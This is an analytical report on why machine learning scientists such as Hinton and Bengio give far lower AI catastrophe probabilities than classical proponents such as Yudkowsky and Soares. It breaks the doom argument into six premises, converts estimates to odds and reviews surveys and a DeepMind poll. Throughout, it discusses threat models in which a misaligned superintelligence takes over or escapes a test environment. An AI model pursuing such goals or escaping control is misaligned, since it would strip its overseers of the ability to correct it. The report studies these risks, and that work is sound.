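# Why machine learning scientists and classical AI-risk proponents give such different catastrophe probabilities

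## The classical argument and the gap to be explained

Geoffrey Hinton, who received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. He gave that figure in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025) and again in September 2026, this time for catastrophic harm, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superhuman AI, puts the chance of extinction at 95 percent or more if current trends continue. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) relayed his estimate from The Times.

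Both men regard the danger as real. In the 2025 interview Hinton called two views extreme and placed himself between them. One is the view of his fellow neural network pioneer Yann LeCun that people will always control the machines they build. The other is the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, that superhuman AI will certainly kill everyone. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, also signed a joint statement on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. The article on Soares's estimate treats their signatures as agreement with him, but the statement gives no probability, so a person could sign it while holding either man's estimate.

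The high estimates rest on the classical argument that superintelligent AI will by default have the wrong goals and will destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Yudkowsky, Soares and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, did the most to develop it. In this report, "classical proponents" means people who defend the argument and give very high probabilities, chiefly Yudkowsky and Soares. "Mainstream scientists" means established machine learning researchers, such as Hinton and Bengio, who take catastrophic risk seriously. "Catastrophe" means either human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future.

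Alignment is the match between the goals an AI system pursues and the goals its developers intended. Classical proponents chiefly doubt that anyone can align a superhuman system even well enough to keep it from killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a system smarter than humanity collectively. In a Guardian interview reported in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, Hinton uses the word more loosely, for anything smarter than people. The difference can matter because a system slightly better than one expert would have a harder time overpowering the world than a system better than everybody together.

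### The argument in six premises

Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises the book's reasoning and objects to much of it. The classical argument, as presented in these sources and MIRI's other writing, can be reduced to six premises.

1. People build superintelligence. Some AI companies openly aim at it and expect to profit from it, AI systems may speed up AI research itself, and no known law of physics keeps machines below the human level. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no date.

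2. Its goals do not reliably match the intended ones. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. An optimisation algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, the weights, until the system performs well, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the weights. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted". They expect training for success to produce systems that act as if they want things, much as a chess engine acts as if it wants to win, and they expect those wants to surprise the trainers. Their comparison is with evolution, which favoured humans who survived and reproduced and got humans who crave ice cream.

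3. Small errors in values matter greatly. This is value fragility, the claim that slightly wrong values, pursued with great power, lead to a nearly worthless future. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The problem* (2025), contains a related but weaker claim, that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for humanity. Someone can believe that about goals in general and still think that a near miss would turn out tolerably.

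4. Capabilities generalize further than alignment. To generalize is to carry over to situations unlike those in training. Classical proponents expect skills to carry over well, because the world itself corrects a false belief or a plan that fails. Nothing in the world corrects a goal that merely happened to score well in training. The resulting generalization gap would widen as systems grew more able, so that a system might behave well in every test and badly once it had options that no test had offered it.

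5. The first critical try must succeed. The first critical try is the first time a system that could take over is in a position to do so, when nobody can undo a failure of alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to launching a space probe, whose defects often show up only when it is out of reach. Soares made the same point about the absence of retries on a podcast, Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025).

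6. Society does not prevent or correct the failure. Governments and companies neither halt the work nor slow it enough beforehand, and people cannot defeat the system afterwards. For the contest itself, Yudkowsky and Soares picture a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. They also doubt that public alarm would help much, since in their view humanity responds poorly to shocks.

The argument can also be divided differently. In a literature review for *Philosophy Compass*, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini divide one version into four steps: AI systems try to gain power, they succeed, their success proves catastrophic, and people build and deploy them despite the danger. A critic who thinks a hostile AI would lose rejects one whole step of this version but only half of premise 6 on the six-premise list. Because the number of rejected premises depends on how the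 argument is divided, the size of the disagreement has to be measured with probabilities.

If catastrophe requires every premise, its probability is the product of their probabilities, each taken on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Multiplying six probabilities of 0.99 gives about 0.94, while multiplying six of 0.73 gives about 0.15. These inputs are invented, but they show that two people could be as far apart as Soares and Hinton without either rejecting any premise outright, if the second person moderately doubted all six. Disagreement about a single premise could also account for nearly all of the gap, if the second person gave it about 0.16 and agreed on the other five.

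### Two explanations of the gap

One possible explanation is that the scientists reject particular premises. Kraus, who is a journalist and not one of the scientists, gives examples of such objections. He argues that the comparison with evolution is flawed because engineers can pause training, test the system and change course, which no one could do with natural selection (premise 2). He doubts that there will be a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first system strong enough to be a point of no return. Without such a break, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe (premises 4 and 5). He also argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that better security at laboratories and AI companies would remove many of a rogue system's options (premise 6). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further in *Where I agree and disagree with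 Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), denying that developers will have to carry alignment across a drastic leap in intelligence. He expects them to keep training systems as ability rises step by step.

The rival explanation is that the scientists accept most of the premises but are more hopeful about what people will do. They may be more hopeful about tractability, which is how likely a given amount of time and technical work is to make powerful AI safe. They may also be more hopeful about coordination, which is whether companies and governments will take the time and precautions that safety requires, including slowing down. The classical thesis leaves room for this optimism because it is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would kill everyone. A scientist could accept that claim and still put the risk at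 15 percent because they expect better techniques to arrive first.

Hinton often talks in this way. In the 2025 interview he called his figure "just gut" and tied it to the hope that enough capable people with enough resources will work out how to build systems that never want to harm humans. He told The Telegraph in October 2026 that humanity will be "toast" unless AI systems care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026). That is close to the classical view of what happens if alignment fails. He is more guarded about coordination. He expects countries to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to replace humans, but wonders whether they will act in time, according to *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技. He also expects a warning shot, a harmful but recoverable AI failure that could prompt people to act.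 His examples, in 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), are a worldwide power cut and a week-long collapse of the global payment system.

Hinton's remarks are not enough to settle the matter, because his estimate may owe as much to other people's opinions as to any argument. When the interviewer pressed him to bet on LeCun or Yudkowsky, he answered that the probability lay somewhere in between and that he did not know where. We therefore need to distinguish a person's own estimate, the probability their own reasoning yields, from their adjusted estimate, which they state after giving weight to what others think. If a scientist's own estimate is well above the adjusted one, part of the gap comes from deference, and neither explanation has to account for that part.

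### What would tell the explanations apart

The most direct evidence is what scientists say about each premise when they discuss it on its own. This evidence supports the first explanation if they deny, with reasons, that alignment generalizes worse than capability or that slightly wrong values ruin the future, and the second if they accept these claims and then talk about research budgets, treaties and time.

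Conditional estimates would be better evidence, but people seldom give them. Suppose a scientist whose estimate is 15 percent were asked to assume that no better alignment method arrives and no government steps in. If the estimate then rose to 80 or 90 percent, the original figure depended on alignment being tractable and governments coordinating. If it hardly changed, the original figure depended on some doubt about the machines themselves or their power to win. MIRI puts the risk of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive near-term policy response, so its estimate is already conditional on one form of coordination failing. That figure alone doesn't show how far the risk would fall if governments did respond.

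People's reactions to news are a third kind of evidence about what their estimates depend on. Someone whose low estimate depends on premise 4 should raise it when experiments show alignment breaking down in new settings, and should change it less in response to a new treaty. Someone who relies on coordination should do roughly the reverse. This evidence is noisier because one event can affect both alignment and coordination. For example, an AI system's escape from a test environment is an alignment failure, but it may also serve as a warning shot that prompts coordination.

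The explanations overlap, most of all at the first critical try. "We only get one try" can mean that a failure at the critical moment is irreversible, or that nothing people learn beforehand will help much. Christiano accepts the first claim and denies the second. He expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments on weaker systems, but worries that companies can build valuable products without having solved alignment. In his view, this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. Hinton also accepts irreversibility. He told The Guardian that if AI takes over, "you don’t get a second chance", yet his estimate stays at 10 to 20 percent. Premise 5, as listed above, claims only that failure is irreversible. How much people can learn beforehand is then a question of tractability, and a scientist who is optimistic about it has not rejected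 the premise. If the premise also included the claim about learning, the same optimism would count as a rejection, and the first explanation would gain support merely from how the premise was defined. Coordination raises a similar difficulty with premise 6, because expecting governments to slow development in time means rejecting part of that premise.

### When a rejected premise changes the total

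Showing that scientists reject a premise only partly explains their estimates, because rejecting it lowers the probability of catastrophe only to the extent that the conclusion depends on it. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that a river will rise over its bank this winter and, independently, a 50 percent chance that a cellar's drain will block. If either event is enough to flood the cellar, the risk of a flood is 95 percent. A colleague who proves that the drain cannot block refutes one of her two reasons, but the risk falls only to 90 percent. If flooding required both events, the risk would start at 45 percent and the same proof would reduce it to zero.

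Value fragility may matter only for systems whose goals come out nearly right. Someone who expects the goals to come out wildly wrong does not need this premise, so giving it up would not reassure them much. Christiano makes a related point about hopes for alignment. Several approaches might each be enough, so refuting one does not rule out the others.

The comparison then takes these steps:

1. Put the estimates on one scale, since some concern extinction and others any catastrophe, some cover a decade and others have no end date, and some assume that policy stays as it is.
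2. Find out from the scientists' own words which premises they reject and which they merely doubt.
3. Work out what giving up value fragility does to the probability.
4. Weigh the evidence on whether alignment generalizes as far as capabilities do.
5. Ask whether there is only one critical try, and how much people can learn before it.
6. Examine tractability and coordination as the rival explanation.
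7. Calculate how much each premise contributes, using the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise version of the argument. The method is the premise swap: replace one person's probability for a premise with another person's and see how far the total moves.
8. Test both explanations against forecasts in which people gave reasons as well as numbers.
9. Decide how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

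## Putting the estimates on one scale

People often quote a probability of catastrophe without its time frame or assumptions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 percent but gives no time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The last two figures come from the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Williams's number is the highest, but he is not necessarily the most pessimistic of the three, because he may think regulation or a slowdown is likely.

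Two estimates are comparable only if they match in four respects, or if we can correct for the mismatch:

- The event. Extinction is narrower than catastrophe, because people could permanently lose control of the future and stay alive. "A very bad outcome" is wider again. Nobody can consistently give the wider event a lower probability than the narrower one.
- The date. A longer period can only raise the probability. A ten-year figure also depends on whether anyone will have built superintelligence by then, which has nothing to do with how dangerous it would be.
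- The condition. Some people assume that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Others assume that no treaty or slowdown intervenes. Others assume nothing and count the chance of a rescue in their figure.
- Whether the figure is the person's own estimate or an adjusted one.

### What each person has said

Hinton has given similar probabilities for different events. In a December 2025 CNN interview, he put the chance that AI takes over the world at 10 to 20 percent, according to Mint's *‘Godfather of AI’ warns software engineering jobs could shrink sharply in 2026*. *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, by Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, cites the same range as his estimate for human extinction within three decades. In September 2026, a BBC presenter asked him whether the chance that AI could kill all humans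 within a decade was greater than 10 percent. He replied that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to make one, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). He added that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*.

Hinton's figures cannot all be exact. A takeover might leave people alive, so it should be more likely than extinction caused by one. A steady risk of 10 percent per decade would come to about 27 percent over three decades (1 − 0.9³), which is above his range. The figures are better read as his rough judgment that the danger is serious and that survival is more likely than not. According to 444.hu, he told The Guardian in November 2026 that he does not consider himself a "doomer", meaning someone who thinks AI will necessarily wipe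 out humanity.

Hinton's own estimate is higher than the 10 to 20 percent he is known for. In 2024 he said he actually thought the risk of "the existential threat" was more than 50 percent. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, quotes this as his personal estimate. In the same answer, Hinton said he doesn't usually give that figure because other people think the risk is lower, and that the 10 to 20 percent takes into account the opinions of everybody he knows. His own estimate may have changed since then.

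Bengio built his figure from parts. In mid-2023 he told the Australian programme Background Briefing that he had arrived at about a 20 percent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". His inputs included a 50 percent chance that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade. He thought it more than 50 percent likely that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. He gave humanity "maybe 50 per cent" to hold off such attacks. If the middle input were exactly 50 percent, the product would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. To reach 20 percent it has to be 80 percent:

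0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20

"More than 50 percent" could mean 80 percent, although Bengio may have used other inputs or rounded loosely. In an October 2025 interview, he warned that hyperintelligent machines could threaten humanity's existence within the next decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. "Could" is compatible with almost any probability, so the 2023 figure is still the one to compare.

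Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that there is a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". This wording is the loosest of all the estimates because it might cover an engineered pandemic or an AI-assisted dictatorship as well as a loss of human control. The first two need not involve an AI system with goals of its own.

Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, described the risk that month in words rather than percentages. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He also wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. He presumably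 thinks an outcome he "expects" is more likely than not, which puts his probability of catastrophe above 50 percent if superintelligence is built that way. He is less definite about deaths, which "could" follow, and a single figure for "doom" would hide that difference.

The classical estimates are all conditional: the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book on the use of current techniques, Soares's 95 percent on current trends continuing, and MIRI's 90 percent on there being no aggressive policy response. They therefore leave out most of the chance that humanity changes course, while Hinton's and Bengio's estimates include it.

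| Person and date | Estimate | Event | By when | Stated condition | Own or adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2024 | more than 50% | "the existential threat" | no date | none | own |
| Hinton, 2025–2026 | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity, takes over, or causes catastrophic harm | usually no date | none | adjusted, by his 2024 account |
| Hinton, September 2026 | about 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade | none | unclear |
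| Bengio, 2023 | about 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic", misuse included | depends on human-level AI within a decade | none | own |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | none | unclear |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "meaningful risk" | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | very near term | none | apparently own |
| Christiano, September 2026 | "I expect" | permanent loss of control | no date | superintelligence without more robust alignment | apparently own |
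| Yudkowsky, 2025 | stated as a certainty, without a percentage | everyone dies | no date | superintelligence from anything like current techniques | own |
| Soares, 2025 | 95% or more | human extinction | no date | current trends continue | apparently own |

### From percentages to odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of disagreement near 0 and 100. The step from 50 to 54 percent is a slight change of mind, while the step from 95 to 99 percent cuts the chance of survival to a fifth. Odds treat the two ends of the scale alike. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

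odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range, gives odds of 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.176 to 1. Soares's 95 percent gives odds of 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1, which is about 108 times as high. His probability of catastrophe is about 6.33 times as high (95 / 15), and his probability of survival is one seventeenth as high (5 / 85). Multiplying 6.33 by 17 gives the same factor of about 108.

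Odds also suit the question because evidence multiplies them. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, a person's new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if catastrophe is coming than if it is not. An experimental result that is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming should move someone from 15 to 26 percent and someone else from 95 to 97.4 percent. Both people have doubled their odds, though the first change is much larger in percentage points. Going from 15 to 95 percent multiplies the odds by 108, which is about 6.75 doublings, so it would take nearly seven such results, each independent of the others.

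| Probability | Odds | Factor needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 to 1 | 171 |
| 15% | 0.18 to 1 | 108 |
| 20% | 0.25 to 1 | 76 |
| 25% | 0.33 to 1 | 57 |
| 40% | 0.67 to 1 | 29 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 19 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 2.1 |

The drawback of odds is that they change a lot with small differences between high probabilities. If Soares's "95 percent or more" meant 99 percent, his odds would be 561 times the odds at 15 percent, instead of 108 times. If we used MIRI's 90 percent, the factor would be 51. Nobody can tell by introspection whether they believe something at 95 or at 99 percent, so the factor of 108 is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

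### Removing deference and timing

The correction for other people's opinions is large for Hinton. Replacing 15 percent with 50 percent multiplies his odds by about 5.7, so Soares's odds are 19 times his instead of 108 times. That removes 2.5 of the 6.75 doublings between them, or 37 percent of the gap. In percentage points, the gap shrinks from 80 to 45, a reduction of 44 percent. The result depends somewhat on Hinton's starting figure. Measured in doublings, the correction removes about 43 percent of the gap if he starts from 10 percent and 32 percent if he starts from 20. These reductions are minimums, since he said "more than 50". If his own estimate were 60 percent, Soares's odds would be about 13 times his.

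Hinton may be right to adjust his estimate, because when equally competent people have thought about a question and disagree, each has some reason to move towards the others. His adjusted estimate may be the better guide for someone deciding how much to spend on safety. It is less useful for finding out which arguments he accepts, because it partly reflects the reasoning of people who reject those arguments. Any explanation of why Yudkowsky does not persuade Hinton has to start from Hinton's estimate before the adjustment, which was that disaster was more likely than not.

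Adjustment also makes agreement among experts less informative. If several people settle near 10 percent after hearing each other's numbers, their judgements are not independent. Kauk (2026) documents an extreme case in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. He asked 241 language models about extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Kauk thinks the models were probably reproducing what people had written, including published polls of experts.

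For Bengio, the useful correction is for timing, because his doubt that AI would reach human level within ten years halves his figure. Without that doubt, the reconstruction above gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and the odds ratio between 95 percent and his figure falls from 76 to about 29. This correction is less secure than Hinton's because it relies on an inferred input and a figure from 2023. Bengio also counted attacks by people using AI, which the classical argument leaves aside. Counting only AI systems acting on their own goals would lower his figure and restore part of the gap.

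We have no comparable breakdown for Amodei. Counting only catastrophe in the strict sense would either lower his 25 percent estimate or leave it unchanged, so this correction could widen the gap between his estimate and Soares's.

### What AI researchers answer when surveyed

Famous individuals are a selected group, and so are the insiders who speak on camera. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, among them Irving and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Nanda put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that its sample is not representative and that mainly people with something to say agreed to talk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

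AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, instead surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports predictions that 2,778 of them made in October 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. AI Impacts reproduces the questions in the *FAQ* on its methods. In the general version, researchers gave the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version added "within the next 100 years". The third covered only disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems.

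The median answer was 5 percent for the general and hundred-year versions and 10 percent for the version about control. The control version should have drawn the same answer as the general one or a lower one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered each version, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, so the groups should have held similar views. Naming a mechanism may have made the danger easier to picture. IFLScience reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance above 10 percent, depending on the version. When respondents instead distributed probability over how good or bad advanced AI would be for humans, 38 percent gave at least 10 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

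The answers varied widely. On the general version, which 1,321 people answered, the mean was 16.2 percent, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk notes that the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so at most one respondent in twenty gave a higher figure. Soares's estimate exceeds nearly all of the answers. Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is close to the mean but well above the median.

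AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. On the general question, the median was now 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across all three versions, 51 percent of the 1,489 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. AI Impacts had written to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, of which it analysed 1,580. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues it drew its list from. The respondents also put a 50 percent chance on machines outperforming people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2042. A typical respondent's estimate for the coming decade would therefore depend much more on when they expect such machines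 than on how dangerous they think the machines would be.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that this framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

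Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts later wrote that its invitations do not mention risk and that 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end of the survey. Half the respondents saw questions about everyday harms such as misinformation and inequality before any mention of extinction. People who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5 percent.

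These replies deal well with the suspicion that worried researchers were overrepresented in the survey. They answer Dietterich less well, because people who have never considered a question may be the most easily influenced by its wording. His point about assuming very advanced machines applies to the question on good and bad outcomes but not to the three extinction questions, which do not contain that assumption. The two sides hardly disagree about the lack of careful analysis. AI Impacts itself describes the answers as rough estimates and says there is little reason to think they are highly reliable.

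Other evidence suggests that the answer format could matter a great deal. In a 2023 study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages. AI Impacts replies that, as far as it knows, researchers have observed this effect only once, and that someone who believed the risk was 0.0001 percent would round to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. This is a fair reply, but it supports only a rough figure, not the difference between 5 and 10 percent. AI Impacts also concedes that it cannot tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and that the share may be low.

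### What remains of the gap

Converting the estimates to the same event changes little on the classical side. Soares's 95 percent is for extinction, so his figure for catastrophe in the wider sense can only be higher. Hinton's figure for catastrophe should also be at least as high as his figure for extinction. The survey answers already cover extinction or comparable disempowerment, so they need no correction. Treating them as estimates of extinction alone makes the gap between them and Soares's estimate look smaller than it is.

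The conditions attached to the estimates matter more, and the classical figures need correcting for them. Suppose, for illustration, that Soares gave a 20 percent chance to a change of course that removed the danger, a possibility his 95 percent estimate excludes. His unconditional estimate would be 0.8 × 95, or 76 percent, which is odds of about 3.2 to 1. Hinton's own estimate is just over 50 percent, so the ratio between their odds would fall from 19 to about 3. A modest chance of political rescue, which Hinton's estimate includes and Soares's does not, could therefore account for most of the gap that remains between them once Hinton's deference to other people's views is removed.

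Without that unknown correction, the odds implied by Hinton's estimate differ from those implied by 95 percent by a factor of up to 19. The factor is about 29 for Bengio if human-level AI arrives within the decade, 57 for Amodei on his loose wording, and 171 for the median respondent in AI Impacts' latest survey. Christiano gives no number in his remark about superintelligence built without better alignment, but he too expects a catastrophe under that condition, which is close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares set. Hinton therefore disagrees with the classical proponents mostly about whether disaster is likely or nearly certain, while the typical researcher doubts that it is likely.

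## Finding out which premises scientists reject

A low estimate does not show which premise a person doubts. Amodei's estimate of 25 percent, for example, could come from believing that alignment usually generalizes, believing that governments will step in, or moderately doubting every premise. In the preamble to *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of 43 reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky complains that his critics have different ideas about why they would survive and want different points answered first.

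To find which premises someone rejects, we have to sort what they have said about each premise into one of four cases. The premise about the first critical try can illustrate all four.

- Rejection: the person has considered the premise and thinks it false or unlikely. Someone who believes that people could switch off a hostile superintelligence at any time rejects the claim that failure would be irreversible.
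- Silence: the person has not addressed the premise. A scientist who talks about unemployment and misinformation has told us nothing about critical tries.
- A weaker version: the person accepts a milder claim that resembles the premise, for instance that a failure would be costly to undo. Anyone who accepts the premise must also accept the milder claim, but the reverse doesn't hold.
- Agreement without the severity: the person accepts the premise as stated but thinks it adds little to the danger. They may agree that there will be only one critical try and expect it to succeed.

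Only scientists' rejection of a premise directly supports the view that they give low estimates because they reject premises. If they accept a premise but not the severity, their answer may even support the rival explanation, since people who expect the critical try to succeed often do so because they are optimistic about technical work or human caution.

Researchers who don't express concern about a risk in a survey haven't necessarily rejected it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* found that only 3 percent of researchers expressed concern about existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use and 9 percent for misinformation. But when Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly about the spread of false information, 86 percent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The two surveys reached different people,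 but it is implausible that the other 91 percent in the British survey think AI cannot spread misinformation. Similarly, the 3 percent figure doesn't show that the other 97 percent reject existential risk, especially since Responsible AI UK found a larger group who worried about the control or alignment of future systems.

Interviews also may not show which premises an expert rejects, because some premises never come up. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports conversations with 17 AI safety experts, none of them from MIRI. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI system might take over, and two explicitly disagreed. The other eight did neither, and McLean warns readers not to count people as opponents of a view they never discussed.

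The alignment researcher Alex Turner, one of the two who disagreed, named the assumption he rejected, gave a reason and said what evidence would have changed his mind, which is more than most critics do. He denied that AI systems have turned out to be "literal genies" that always misinterpret a request. His reason was that a user can ask a language model for a short program in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. He would have changed his mind if users had to spell out every requirement, such as which operating system they were using and that the program should be short. He still thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for it.

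### Eight DeepMind researchers on Yudkowsky's list

In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their opinions on all 43 of Yudkowsky's points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives their anonymous verdicts, on a scale from "agree" through "unclear" to "disagree", and their anonymous comments. Each point had a one- or two-sentence summary, usually copied from Yudkowsky's text. Some respondents judged the original wording and others judged the summaries, although everyone had read the original list at some point.

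The team agreed strongly with much of the classical argument. The claims with the most agreement included that AI is not limited to human ability, that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, and that some problems may first appear only in dangerous settings. One respondent suspected that the first claim was a major source of disagreement with the broader machine learning community.

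Point 3 is the first critical try. All four comments on it came from people who mostly agreed. Two called the point misleading and cited Christiano's distinction, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, between having to succeed on that try and being unable to learn anything beforehand. A third thought that a failed attempt at alignment might not be quite as irrecoverable as making no attempt, and added that the point is true by definition if "dangerous" simply means that failure leads to extinction. The fourth said that getting it right might depend heavily on holding back the system's capabilities until alignment works.

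Throughout the poll, the team noticed that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how severe its implications were. Many of them answered "mostly agree", "unclear" or "mostly disagree". The team concluded that it should have collected two scores, one for the statement and one for its implications for risk. The comments support this conclusion, since on eight of the 43 points at least one respondent mostly agreed with the point but also called it misleading.

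Probabilities make the difference exact. If S is a statement and C is catastrophe, then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C given S) + P(not S) × P(C given not S)

Suppose two people both give S a probability of 0.9. The first thinks the probability of catastrophe is 0.95 if S is true and 0.5 if S is false, so their overall probability is 0.905. The second puts those conditional probabilities at 0.15 and 0.1, so their overall probability is 0.145. These inputs are invented, but they reproduce the gap between Soares's and Hinton's estimates without any disagreement about S. To find out where such people differ, researchers would have to ask them for P(S) and both conditional probabilities. The DeepMind poll collected only a rough version of P(S).

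The team was divided on point 4, that the world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. Three of the four comments on it are "unclear" and one is "mostly disagree". One respondent thought worldwide cooperation would be very difficult, but that cooperation between Western laboratories was feasible and might be enough to end the most dangerous period or buy time. Another expected cooperation to be hard and unlikely but noted that extreme circumstances can produce extreme political changes. These respondents had political reasons for doubting part of premise 6, that society will fail to prevent the disaster.

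Point 6 drew some of the most disagreement. It is the claim that someone must use an aligned AI system for a "pivotal act", a large task that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. The team accepted that something has to end the period of acute risk, but not that it has to be a drastic, unilateral act by a small group. One respondent thought AGI would be better used to explain the risks, improve regulation or advance alignment. Counting "disagree" verdicts on point 6 would overstate how much the team disagrees with Yudkowsky, because some respondents objected mainly to the framing.

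Point 12 is that operating at a highly intelligent level is drastically different from operating at a lower one, so alignment achieved at the lower level may not last. The team did not list it among the points with the most agreement, disagreement or controversy. The only comment on it is a clear rejection, but it gives one respondent's view rather than the team's. The respondent mostly disagreed because the point seemed to rely on a "sharp left turn", a sudden leap in capabilities that alignment does not keep up with, and they thought such a leap was not that likely.

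A later critic, the pseudonymous writer lc, disputed only the severity of point 12. In *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, lc judged the point weakly true but thought Yudkowsky used it to support a larger, mistaken claim. lc argued that the methods that aligned an old model do not have to work on a much later one, because developers only have to handle the changes from each model to the next. A commenter replied that the point was only meant to spell out a basic assumption.

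Point 21 is the generalization gap. The team listed it among its most controversial points, so some of the eight alignment specialists polled in 2022 must have doubted it. We can't learn their reasons from the poll, because neither of the two comments is from a doubter. One respondent agreed, and the other mostly agreed but was hopeful that AGI might generalize alignment, since humans can manage to.

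None of the 43 summaries asks directly about value fragility.

The sample is small and unusual, because it consists of eight people from one company who had chosen to work on alignment. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. The verdicts on each point are sorted from "agree" to "disagree", so we cannot match answers to individuals. This means we cannot tell whether the people who doubted point 21 also hoped for cooperation, or multiply one person's answers to get the overall probability they imply.

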